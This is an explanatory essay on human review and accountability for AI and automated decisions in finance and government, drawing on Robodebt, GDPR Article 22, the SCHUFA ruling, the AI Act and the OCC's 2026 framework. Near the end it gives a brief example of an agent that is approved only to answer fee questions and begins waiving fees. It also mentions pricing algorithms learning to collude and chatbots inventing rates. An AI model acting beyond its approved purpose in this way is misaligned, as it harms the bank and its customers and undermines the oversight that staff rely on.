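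A second objection is that managers may understand the danger but keep using the system because it makes money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bankers had little reason to stop selling complex products whose risks they didn't understand. Buckley and colleagues accept that their proposal leaves the profit motive in place, but say personal liability at least gives managers a reason to resist it. They give much the same answer to the risk that pricing algorithms learn to collude, since the firm may also profit from the collusion.

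Too much personal liability can also do harm. Capable managers may avoid AI and leave it to less thoughtful colleagues, and managers with separate responsibilities may pay less attention to each other's work. The paper therefore recommends some shared duties alongside the individual ones, and suggests letting a start-up's board meet the experience requirements as a group. It also raises the possibility of "blame-free remediation", in which organisations learn from AI failures without punishment. That is hard to combine with personal liability, because managers who fear for their careers have a reason to hide failures.

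The last obstacle is cultural. Buckley and colleagues had seen senior finance professionals, including some at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they wouldn't have accepted from other suppliers. They recommend asking seven questions from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, including whether something simpler and more transparent would work just as well and whether the system can detect when its output may be unreliable.

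The human in the paper's subtitle, "Putting the Human in the Loop", is mainly the responsible manager, who would usually be described as over the loop rather than in it. The argument gives good reasons for having such a manager, but it doesn't require anyone to read a particular loan refusal before the bank sends it.

### Whether someone must look at each output

According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before generative AI.

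This is a good objection to the extra premise. A bank's head of payments can answer for millions of transfers by showing how the bank tests its system, how often transfers go wrong and what happens when they do. Checking every transfer would add little. But this kind of answer covers only the process, and people also ask about single decisions and the harm that followed.

| What someone answers for | A question they can expect | What they need in order to answer | Who answers in the invented authority |
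|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Why did you label this firm non-compliant? | Reasons based on this firm's report | The analyst who checked the label, or the head if the analyst recorded the reasons |
| A process | Why did you rely on this tool, and how often is it wrong? | Test results, error rates and the power to stop the tool | The head of payments supervision |
| An outcome | What will you do for the people you harmed? | Money and the authority to put things right | The authority itself |

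A good answer at one level can be useless at another. Telling a customer that the model is right 97% of the time doesn't explain why the bank refused her mortgage, and a board can't work out how often the model is wrong from a credit officer's careful notes on one refusal. A firm can also compensate customers for a loss without establishing which employee, if any, was at fault.

Instead of reviewing every output, a firm could have a person examine only the decisions that people challenge. This can work well if the firm can correct a mistake before it does much damage, but not if the harm comes first, as it did for the families who lost child benefit for weeks while they proved they still lived in the UK. It also misses people who don't know they have anything to challenge. If the invented authority wrongly labels a firm compliant, the firm won't complain, and its customers probably don't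 know the label exists.

The extra premise is therefore not generally true. Reviewing an output beforehand is most justified when someone is entitled to reasons for that particular decision, or when a later correction would come too late.

### What the British regime asks of senior managers

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime mainly makes senior managers answerable for a process. It began with banks in 2016 and extended to insurers in 2018 and most other FCA-regulated firms in December 2019. Regulators must approve a firm's senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. Managers can delegate, but as Buckley and colleagues explain, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and to make sure that person does the job.

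The law also limits what a manager has to answer for. To act against a manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A wrong credit score doesn't prove that the manager failed to take those steps, so a regulator would be more interested in whether the manager had asked for error rates, acted on warnings and given the reviewers enough time.

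The reviewer also has duties under the regime's conduct rules, which cover most employees and require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. A credit officer who approves refusals without opening the files could therefore breach a rule, even if a senior manager is responsible for the process.

A regulator applied these ideas to a technology failure at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group. The platform failed, and customers had trouble using branches, telephone banking and online accounts. TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £48.65 million.

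In April 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling the case. The PRA found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its arrangement with Sabis properly. TSB should have kept reassessing whether Sabis was capable of the work and obtained better assurance that it was ready to run the platform.

Abarca answered for how TSB had satisfied itself that the supplier was ready, and nobody suggested he should have inspected individual payments. TSB answered for the outcome and compensated its customers. The same reasoning could easily apply to a bank that buys an AI model, although no AI was involved in this case. A manager who accepts a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy without testing it takes a similar risk.

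### Reviewers who take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger of giving someone responsibility without enough control. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

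The junior analyst in the invented authority could be in a similar position. If she has one 40-hour week to check 10,000 fields, she has about 14 seconds for each, including the time to find it in the auditor's report. If she misses a wrong figure, her name is on the approval, and the manager who set the deadline can say that a person checked it.

Elish's objection shows that an organisation can't make someone answerable by adding an "approve" button, not that review is pointless. The fourth step in the argument requires a reviewer who examined the result and could have changed it, and the analyst meets neither condition if she has 14 seconds and needs her manager's permission to reject anything. She can fairly answer for ignoring an error that she saw or had time to find, but the manager should answer for the deadline.

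The British test of reasonable steps can help here because it focuses on the person who organised the work. Under a stricter rule that blamed senior managers for every failure, they too could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. For example, a firm might give someone an impressive title such as "AI manager" but no power to delay a launch.

### Reviewers who make a bad tool look safe

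A reviewer can also do harm by making others trust a tool they should have rejected. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms without good evidence that people can. According to Green, such policies let agencies adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will oversee it, and then blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

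In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the language that companies and researchers use. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", is their word for descriptions that mention a human in order to present a system in the best possible light. They think the loop metaphor makes this easier. In a real control loop, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends back an instruction that changes what the machine does. But when a friend keeps you "in the loop", you only receive information and probably won't have to act. A company can therefore say it has a human in the loop when an employee only receives copies of decisions.

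Wilson and colleagues note that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm may gain a legal advantage by describing a person as involved. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often firms do this. They also cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

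Defenders of review can reply that even a mediocre reviewer catches some errors, so a bad tool is better with a reviewer than without one. This is true if the organisation would have used the tool anyway, but Green's point is that it might not have. If a regulator or board approves a tool only because of the promised review, a weak reviewer can leave people worse off than if nobody had offered one. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what the organisation would have done if no reviewer had been available.

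Green proposes keeping human oversight but putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should justify using one and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to examine both. Such evidence matters because staff decided on every child benefit suspension, and most of the suspensions were still wrong.

### When the decision-maker is a supervisor

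The case for reviewing individual outputs is stronger for supervisors than for most firms, because public law more often requires supervisors to justify individual decisions. In *AI and Central Banks*, Liu, Gullo and Bechara, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explain that central banks must take well-reasoned and proportionate actions, and remain accountable even if an AI tool hallucinates or relies on biased data. They compare this with outsourcing, where an organisation remains responsible for work it gives to a supplier. They also think central banks should be able to explain how far an AI output influenced a decision.

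EU law requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions, and courts enforce this. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled fines of €4.8 million that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had imposed on three companies in the Crédit Agricole group for breaking capital rules. The court agreed that the companies had broken the rules, but found that the ECB hadn't adequately explained how it set the amounts. The case didn't involve AI, but an official who adopted a figure from a model and couldn't explain it would have the same problem.

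English law has no general duty to give reasons, but financial services legislation requires them in the FCA's formal enforcement notices. In judicial review, a court considers whether a public authority acted lawfully, for example whether it took the relevant facts into account and reached a decision that a reasonable authority could reach. Evidence that the authority's tool is accurate on average doesn't show that its decision about a particular firm was lawful. English courts are also cautious about reasons that an authority gives only after someone has challenged its decision. It is therefore safer for a person to examine the case and record the reasons before the authority acts.

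An Australian tax case shows that the absence of a person can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on the taxpayer's debt. The officer hadn't checked the finished letter. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the taxpayer couldn't rely on the letter because it wasn't a decision, as no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

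Officials may also lose some legal protection. Many countries protect supervisory staff from lawsuits over what they do in good faith, so that they can act against powerful banks without fear. Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks* reports a warning from IMF legal experts that reliance on AI without meaningful oversight may strain these protections. The concern is probably that good faith implies an honest attempt to do the job, which may be difficult to show for an official who signs whatever the software produces.

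Senior officials have publicly accepted the principle. In *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech for the ECB, Machado (2025) said that the ECB "will not outsource public-interest judgements to opaque black boxes". For example, when the ECB assesses whether someone is fit to help run a bank, its Heimdall tool reads and translates the questionnaires that banks submit and highlights passages, but supervisors make the assessment. For important outputs that affect banks, Machado wants human judgement at the heart of the work and "not merely 'in the loop'".

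Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, takes a similar position. In *The Global State of SupTech*, Amstad (2026) describes a tool that suggests passages to examine more closely before FINMA inspects a firm. One model suggests the passages, and a second checks each suggestion against the text. Amstad said that the tool, which was still a proof of concept in June 2026, never makes a decision and that judgement and responsibility stay with FINMA's staff.

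Such a tool can still influence decisions a good deal. If inspectors read only the passages that pass both models, they can explain what they did with those passages, but nobody has judged the ones the models left out. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, raises the same concern about monetary policy, where AI can shape the information that officials see before they decide. When a bank uses AI to write a document and the supervisor uses AI to read it, Machado suggests that supervisors sample the raw data, compare the bank's account with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat.

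Practice elsewhere seems to lag behind these statements. Resch, in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, cites a survey in which 67% of supervisory agencies were using, piloting or exploring AI. About 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for it, and only 5% published reports on how AI affected their decisions.

The duty to give reasons also covers only some decisions. In the invented authority, it applies to an enforcement notice that follows a "non-compliant" label. Firms are usually chosen for inspection earlier and without a formal notice, and a mistaken "compliant" label leads to no notice.

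### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example of what can happen when a government automates a decision and nobody with the power to stop it does. People on welfare had to report their income every fortnight because their benefit depended on what they earned in that period. The Australian Computer Society explains that the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual pay data from the tax office. The department often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year.

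Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would divide his annual income of A$26,000 by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then count A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight he was out of work, and demand money back.

Before the scheme, the department's compliance officers investigated when the two sets of records disagreed. They could ask employers for payroll details to establish what someone had earned in each fortnight, and they handled around 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 an online system sent people letters asking them to explain the difference, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system could use the average to calculate a debt. At its peak the system started about 20,000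 cases a week. The government no longer had officers look for the evidence, and left recipients to prove that a debt was wrong.

The Robodebt scheme needed someone with the authority to reject its method, not just an officer checking its output. According to Services Australia, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, and one of its early versions was a manual programme. Officers in that version also used averages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and didn't comply with the law on calculating income. A reviewer who only checked whether the system had divided by 26 correctly would have approved every unlawful debt.

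Some officials did see the problem. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document that mentioned this possible need, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The Royal Commission found that the version later sent to cabinet was misleading.

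Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA, 2024). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers therefore bore the financial cost of the outcome.

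Deciding which individuals should answer for the process took longer. The Royal Commission's final report in July 2023 found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, for failing to act on information that averaging was unlawful. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

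By June 2024, the Public Service Commission had found conduct breaches by seven current and former public servants, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The number had risen to 12 by the time the commission finished its work that September. Current staff could face penalties ranging from a reprimand to demotion, but these penalties did not apply to people who had left the public service.

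The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them, saying this wouldn't add value in the public interest. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* reports that the NACC's independent inspector found its commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision, although he had declared a conflict of interest. Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals* reports that Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and reversed it.

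The investigation ended in 2026 with a 445-page report. A critical opinion article in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, describes the report as all but exonerating Morrison and Campbell. The NACC questioned 39 witnesses, including the six people referred to it, and published their names. It held the hearings in private, so the people who had received the debts could read its conclusions but couldn't watch the officials being questioned.

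## Checking what the rules require of human review

An organisation setting up a review needs to know what the law already requires, and rules that sound alike can require different things. Some require a person only if a customer asks for one. Some apply to the company that builds the software, and others apply to the bank that uses it. Several widely discussed documents aren't binding. For each text, it is worth checking when a person is required, what that person must be able to do, who has the duty, and whether the text is law, guidance or only an aid for examiners.

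### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to make a European lender involve a person in a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

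A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore have an employee take part in every decision, or rely on an exception and have an employee intervene when an applicant asks.

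The word "solely" creates the loophole mentioned earlier, which a firm can use by describing a person as involved. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities responded that oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the authorities are likely to read the law.

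### When a score counts as the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender unfavourable information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

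In the SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have little protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency, which does know, would not have made a decision.

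A lender's process can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a credit officer handles the last step. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly" and didn't rule on a bank that uses its own model. Still, a bank whose officers refuse nearly every applicant below a certain score would probably struggle to show that the officers make the decisions.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns what the applicant can learn after the decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company could instead explain how far different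 data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

A bank that buys credit scores also needs the main reasons for each score. An officer who receives only the number 412 can't tell the applicant why it is low, or notice that the agency still lists a debt she has repaid.

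In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the situations in which a firm may take fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new wording would also make clear that a firm can call automation "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have taken the decision. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Act changes described below and doesn't appear to have been adopted by late 2026, so firms should keep using the existing wording.

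The argument about "solely" doesn't arise under a newer law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most personal loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the lender must provide human intervention when the applicant asks for it, even if an officer has already looked at the score. Human intervention means an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

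### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. It classifies AI as high-risk if its purpose is to assess individuals' creditworthiness, set their credit scores, or assess risk and set prices for them in life and health insurance. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. Lending to companies is not listed as high-risk, so a bank could use the same technique in a high-risk system for mortgages and an unlisted one for corporate loans.

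Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is behaving oddly, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it did not flag, even when other available evidence points the other way.

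Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it buys one, the vendor must provide a way to override a score, and the bank must choose a credit officer who is allowed to use it.

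Neither article requires a person to approve each credit score. The Act does have such a rule for one technology, remote identification of people by face or other biometric features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For credit, the Act lets the provider and the bank decide whether the overseer checks every refusal, a sample, or only the cases the system marks as unusual.

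These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. The GDPR applies in the meantime. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with existing banking law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. It planned to spend 2026 and 2027 helping supervisors reach a common understanding. Banks should therefore expect to fit AI oversight into their existing credit and governance procedures.

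### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A firm may now use software alone to make significant decisions about people in most circumstances, with stricter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve an employee only if the applicant objects.

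Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in reaching it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

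The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI, which it set out to revise after the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

HMRC's child benefit suspensions, made before the new provisions took effect, show how much depends on this test. Without the PAYE check, HMRC's staff had little to weigh against the travel records. Arguably, staff in this position can't give a decision meaningful consideration, however conscientious they are.

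Bank supervisors have focused on the models themselves. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets out principles for model risk management, meaning a bank's procedures for approving, validating and monitoring the models it relies on. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of models, rank them by importance and complexity, have independent staff validate them, and make a senior manager responsible for the framework. A bank can meet these expectations without anyone reviewing individual loan refusals.

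### What the American agencies left out in April

US federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review a credit decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must be able to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, but software may make the decision. In the United States, expectations for human reviewers therefore come mostly from bank supervisors.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as risk-based. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. According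 to Quartz (2026), the agencies also said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they would not criticise a bank for departing from it.

The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an LLM that summarises the applicant's file or an agent that pays out the loan. The OCC addressed this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, which Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the first AI-specific supervisory framework from a federal bank regulator.

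### The OCC's framework for examiners

"Super intelligence", or SI, in the bulletin's title means what federal law had called artificial intelligence. An executive order introduced the term in autumn 2026. It doesn't imply a machine cleverer than people, so it also covers a chatbot that answers employees' questions.

The OCC (2026) framework has sixteen components, ranging from data governance to internal audit. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure or misuse grow. Technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

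Human review is one of the sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" in its usual sense of prior approval. Its "human-on-the-loop" involves active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene, so a dashboard alone is not enough. For example, if a payment agent completes an irreversible transfer in two seconds, an analyst who reads the log an hour later had no practical ability to stop it.

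Besides consequences, a bank may consider how autonomous the system is, how many actions it takes and whether they can be reversed. The framework also sorts uses into four tiers. The table is based on Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
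| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; a person must be in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
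| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

The OCC's tiers are illustrative. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each tier. A product's name is also a poor guide to its tier. Help with writing code is generally in the lowest tier, but it is in tier 2 if the code changes the bank's internal systems or access to its data.

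The tier for the earlier mortgage example depends on what the bank automates. If the software recommends refusals and a credit officer decides, the process resembles AI-assisted underwriting in tier 2. If the software refuses applicants immediately by itself, it belongs with real-time credit decisions in tier 1. A tool that only summarises an applicant's documents for the officer's memo might be in tier 3, although a summary that omits a large debt could still lead to a bad loan.

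A weakness of this design is that human oversight helps determine the tier. A bank that adds a mandatory reviewer may be able to treat a tool as less risky, which justifies lighter controls elsewhere, such as less testing. If the reviewer approves everything, the review does nothing to make up for the lost testing. This is Green's objection to human oversight on a smaller scale. Crowell & Moring seem to have the problem in mind when they advise banks to be ready to prove the oversight their risk assessments rely on.

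### Expertise, information, authority and capacity

The OCC's most useful contribution for anyone setting up a review is its description of the reviewer. A reviewer may need enough expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change, pause or halt what the system does. This is meant to keep human roles from being reduced to "a nominal click", an OCC phrase quoted by Crowell & Moring.

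Consider the credit officer who approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon:

- She has the expertise if she knows the bank's lending rules and can recognise a payslip that doesn't match the salary in the application.
- She has the information if the screen shows her that payslip. If it shows only a score and a green or red box, she can't check whether the software read the document correctly.
- She has the authority if she can grant a loan that the model wants to refuse. If she needs a manager's signature to disagree but not to agree, she has less authority than her job title suggests.
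- Her capacity is the easiest to calculate. An afternoon of four hours gives her 48 seconds for each application.

Most of the other regimes mention reviewers' competence and authority, but fewer mention their capacity. The AI Act's "necessary support" could include enough time, though this isn't explicit. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC recognises in its framework that approving a high volume of cases, or monitoring a system that leaves too little time to intervene, can undermine oversight. An examiner could therefore ask whether the bank has reviewers and how many cases each one handles.

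Lawyers have described this test more and less strictly. An article in the National Law Review says a reviewer "must have" the four attributes, while Greenberg Traurig writes that a reviewer "may need" them. The weaker version is probably more accurate, since Mayer Brown describes the whole framework as largely permissive, with many references to what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Another part of the framework concerns errors that a reviewer could overlook even with plenty of time. The OCC suggests that a bank define, in testable terms, what a system is for and which of its actions need a person's approval. Examiners may treat any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank approves an agent to answer questions about fees, and the agent begins to waive them. An employee who reads one waiver may find it fair and approve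 it. To notice the failure, the employee has to know that the agent was not allowed to waive fees.

### An aid for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin that accompanies the framework, describes it as support for examiners, the OCC staff who inspect banks. The framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

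Most banks will probably read the framework closely anyway, because they can learn from it what examiners may ask. A poor answer alone has limited consequences. Under rules that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only if the bank has broken a banking-related law or followed an imprudent practice that meets certain criteria for financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the framework doesn't by itself meet that test.

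An error that a weak review lets through may itself break the law. The OCC reminds examiners that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) points out that the OCC specifically mentions invented statements about fees and rates. A bank whose chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate could break consumer protection law, even if an employee approved the message. Adding a reviewer is therefore no defence unless the reviewer catches the mistake.

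The document is also an example of the practice it describes. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The disclosure shows that a person could change the text, but not how long they spent on it or what they compared it with.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and India

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, and match their controls, including human oversight, to that rating. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (World Economic Forum, June 2026) still described the guidelines as proposals,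 though the consultation had closed, and said they would hold boards and senior management responsible for decisions in lending, risk and fraud.

Even in final form, MAS guidelines are not law. An institution that ignores them commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses how risky the institution is. MAS has published a separate framework for controlling agents while they run.

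MAS principles from 2018 suggest that customers should have a way to ask about decisions made with AI, appeal against them and request a review. The principles are voluntary, and customers can use these options only if they know that AI was involved.

In a November 2024 circular, Hong Kong's securities regulator told licensed firms that use an LLM for investment recommendations, advice or research to have a person check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. Few other financial rules require human review so explicitly. The circular also specifies what the reviewer must check, so correcting only the tone of an investment note isn't enough. It doesn't specify how thorough the check must be, so firms still have to decide whether reviewers need to open every cited document.

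A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, published its recommendations in August 2025. One of its seven principles is that AI should support human decisions but give way to human judgement. The committee also wanted strong governance before firms deploy autonomous systems, and human oversight, especially for medium- and high-risk uses. The recommendations don't bind banks until the RBI turns them into directions, and they don't specify what human overseers must check.

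Malaysia has proposed a right to human review. According to the World Economic Forum, the reviewer would need the authority and competence to overrule the system. This requirement resembles the one in the European guidelines of 2018.

### What "meaningful" leaves open

Regulators that give details mostly agree that a reviewer needs the competence to judge an output and the authority to reject it. Many also call for stronger oversight where the possible harm is greater. But none of their texts sets a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum catch rate (the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects). A credit officer could be qualified and have full authority to override the model, yet still miss most of its errors.

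Regulators have a reason for not setting a minimum review time. Comparing a salary with a payslip may take ten seconds, whereas judging whether one director dominates a board requires reading the minutes. A single minimum would be pointless for the first task and far too short for the second. Firms might also treat it as a target and stop checking once they reached it.

This flexibility means that a firm can't be sure in advance that its review is adequate. A court or regulator may decide only after the harm, when it knows which error the reviewer missed. It might follow the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court was more interested in how strongly the lender relied on the score than in who formally took the decision. A firm that expects to defend its review would be wise to record what its reviewers saw and how they dealt with it.

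Most of these rules would hardly affect the invented authority with 400 reports. The GDPR protects people, so it wouldn't apply to a label on a company, though it might apply to a label on a sole trader. The AI Act's creditworthiness category also concerns individuals, and the OCC's framework concerns banks. The authority's duties when it labels a payment company non-compliant come mainly from the public law described earlier. No AI-specific rule sets how many of the 10,000 fields an analyst should check.

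| Regime | When is a person required? | What must the person be able to do? | Who has the duty? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In significant decisions about people, unless an exception applies; on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Change the decision after considering all relevant data, according to the 2018 guidelines | The organisation deciding, or a credit agency whose score it draws on strongly | EU law, with non-binding guidelines |
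| Consumer Credit Directive | On request, if a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Explain and review the assessment and the decision | Lenders | EU law, applied through national laws from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system, such as credit scoring of individuals, is in use; not for each output | Understand, question, override and stop the system | The provider designs for oversight; the deployer assigns people | EU law, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
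| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request after a significant automated decision | Have "meaningful" involvement, which the Act doesn't define | The organisation deciding | UK law, with guidance |
| PRA SS1/23 | To validate and oversee models; not for each output | Challenge the model independently of its developers | Banks with permission to use their own capital models | Supervisory expectations |
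| US guidance of April 2026 | No rule for individual outputs; leaves out generative and agentic AI | No test for reviewers of individual outputs | Nobody; written for banks that use models | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Never strictly; more direct oversight may suit uses with serious consequences | Reject, change, pause or halt, with enough expertise, information, authority and capacity | Nobody; examiners may use it at national banks and other OCC-supervised institutions | Aid for examiners |
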